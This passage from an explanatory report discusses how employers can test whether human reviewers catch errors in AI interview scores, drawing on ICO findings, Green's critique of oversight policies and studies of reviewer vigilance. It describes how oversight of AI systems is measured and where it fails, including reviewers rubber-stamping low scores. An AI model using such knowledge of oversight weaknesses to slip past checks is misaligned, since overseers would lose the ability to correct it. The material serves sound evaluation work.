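The formula treats the 100 results as independent. They won't be if ten reviewers each get ten inserted errors, because some reviewers will be better than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between two results from the same reviewer, the 100 results carry only about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 57% to 81%.

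The test also needs to include correct scores, to show whether reviewers are judging better or just objecting more. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 wrong scores and wrongly doubt 20 of 100 correct ones, and after a training course they catch 80 and wrongly doubt 32. They now object more often, but their d′, a measure of how well people tell wrong scores from correct ones, has gone from 1.37 to 1.31.

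*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used the same method on AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The study did not measure false positives, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Although the reviewers were machines, this matters for hiring because a transcript can also lose half an answer. A test that plants only garbled words could miss the fault that harms applicants most.

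Some judgements have no known right answer, such as whether an applicant would be good at the job. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment in selective college admissions, avoids this problem by testing only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. An employer could show one group of managers an interview with a score of 41 and another group the same interview with a score of 58. If the managers shown the higher score are more likely to invite the applicant, they are relying on the score, whichever score is right.

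### Making tests realistic without harming applicants

The best source of test errors is the system's own past mistakes. Stored interviews that the system once mis-scored contain realistic errors, and they can serve as tests if the employer is still allowed to use the recordings. When people invent errors instead, they tend to produce ones similar to those they already know about.

How often errors appear in a test also affects how well reviewers catch them. People miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, so reviewers who face 100 wrong scores among 200 cases will probably do better than they do at work, where about 30% of alerts are real. The error rate a reviewer expects can matter too, even when the reviewer is an AI. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked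 seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may react differently, but an employer should at least avoid announcing an error rate that doesn't match normal work.

AESIA wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments, because using it in production could cause a real error. This restriction is clearly right for insulin doses, but reviewers know they are in a test and may take more care than usual. The result would then be closer to their best performance than to their average.

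Hiring allows a compromise that the guideline does not describe. Volunteers could record interviews as fictional applicants, and the software could mix these into the normal queue while keeping them out of every ranking and shortlist. The employer should never change a real applicant's score for a test, because if the reviewer missed the change, a real person would be rejected. With 100 fictional cases a year, reviewers would see eight or nine a month and spend less than two hours a month on them.

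The ICO lists a related option, mystery shopping, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers' input is meaningful.

Tests stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them. Reviewers might notice that fictional applicants never have an email history, or that the same volunteer has applied twice. Telling reviewers that tests take place, but not when, is fairer than secrecy and may keep them attentive. If it does, the measured rate applies only while the tests continue. It is also worth placing some errors late in a shift, because Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many routine approvals.

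Oversight that passes one test may not keep working. On-the-loop oversight depends on vigilance, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley showing that vigilance decays. An employer that tests managers only in the first month could mistake early alertness for a lasting habit, so it should repeat the test after several months and after any major update.

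### Evidence from oversight in use

The UK has the most relevant recent evidence on hiring. The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026). *Recruitment rewired* reports that more than 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. ICO counts those rejections as solely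 automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

That employer would have passed a checklist because it had a reviewer, training, a dashboard and access to every answer. The finding also matters for the running example because transcription errors lower scores, so the applicants who most need a review are among those whose answers managers are least likely to read. Any inserted-error test should therefore put wrong scores among the low scorers, and the employer should compare how long managers spend on high and low scores.

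The ICO's findings show that token review happens in real hiring, but not how often it happens or how many applicants it harms. The ICO did not carry out an audit or count wrong scores, and employers that volunteer may be more careful than others.

Such measurements are scarce. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, finds that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms mostly use simulated conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial tasks and proxy measures, or on theory alone.

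Child protection offers a better model. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how professionals use an algorithm's information. It uses an index of suspected maltreatment, built from hospital records, that does not depend on what the professionals thought of their own decisions. The trial tested a decision aid, not a safeguard against a faulty one, but an employer could borrow the design by randomly assigning each vacancy to one of two review procedures and having an assessor check a sample of the final decisions without knowing which procedure was used.

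### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that governments should demand this kind of evidence before they use an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

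Green therefore wants institutions to take more responsibility. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in a given decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could use the algorithm, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Policy has not moved far in this direction. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

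Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar were more optimistic. According to Langer and colleagues, they saw oversight as the last of several safeguards and thought it could become effective only through repeated evaluation and redesign. On this view, a reviewer who catches 56% of errors may be useful. If better audio and a better speech recogniser halve the wrong scores from 250 to 125, the same catch rate leaves 55 uncorrected instead of 110. There is also some evidence that people can catch a tool's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in a real institution where staff departed from a tool's scores when they were wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

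This reply answers the first flaw Green identifies better than the second. Poor reviewers can improve, and a last safeguard doesn't have to be perfect. But the promise of human review may be why an organisation never repairs the earlier safeguards. An employer can ask whether it would still use the scoring tool if reviewers caught no errors. If not, its decision to use the tool rests entirely on review, and it needs evidence that review works before real applicants depend on it.

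Iteration also places a burden on the first people affected. An organisation could learn some of the same lessons earlier by testing on stored or fictional cases. *READY or Not* (2026) shows how to include human review in such a test for AI agents, by measuring its success rate or stating an assumed rate, and then checking the whole arrangement on new cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two of the systems it tested differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 5,000 interviews a month, a gap of that size would mean 480 extra reviews, which a buyer comparing only accuracy would not have expected.

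Tests before deployment cannot reproduce the effects of months of routine, so it makes sense to require reviewers to pass a test first and to keep measuring their performance afterwards. The employer could require them to catch at least 60% of inserted errors, with the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the average, reaching that figure. Catching 70 of 100 errors would only just pass if the results were independent, and would fail once the employer allowed for differences between reviewers. The employer would then have to run a larger test, improve the review or postpone the system.
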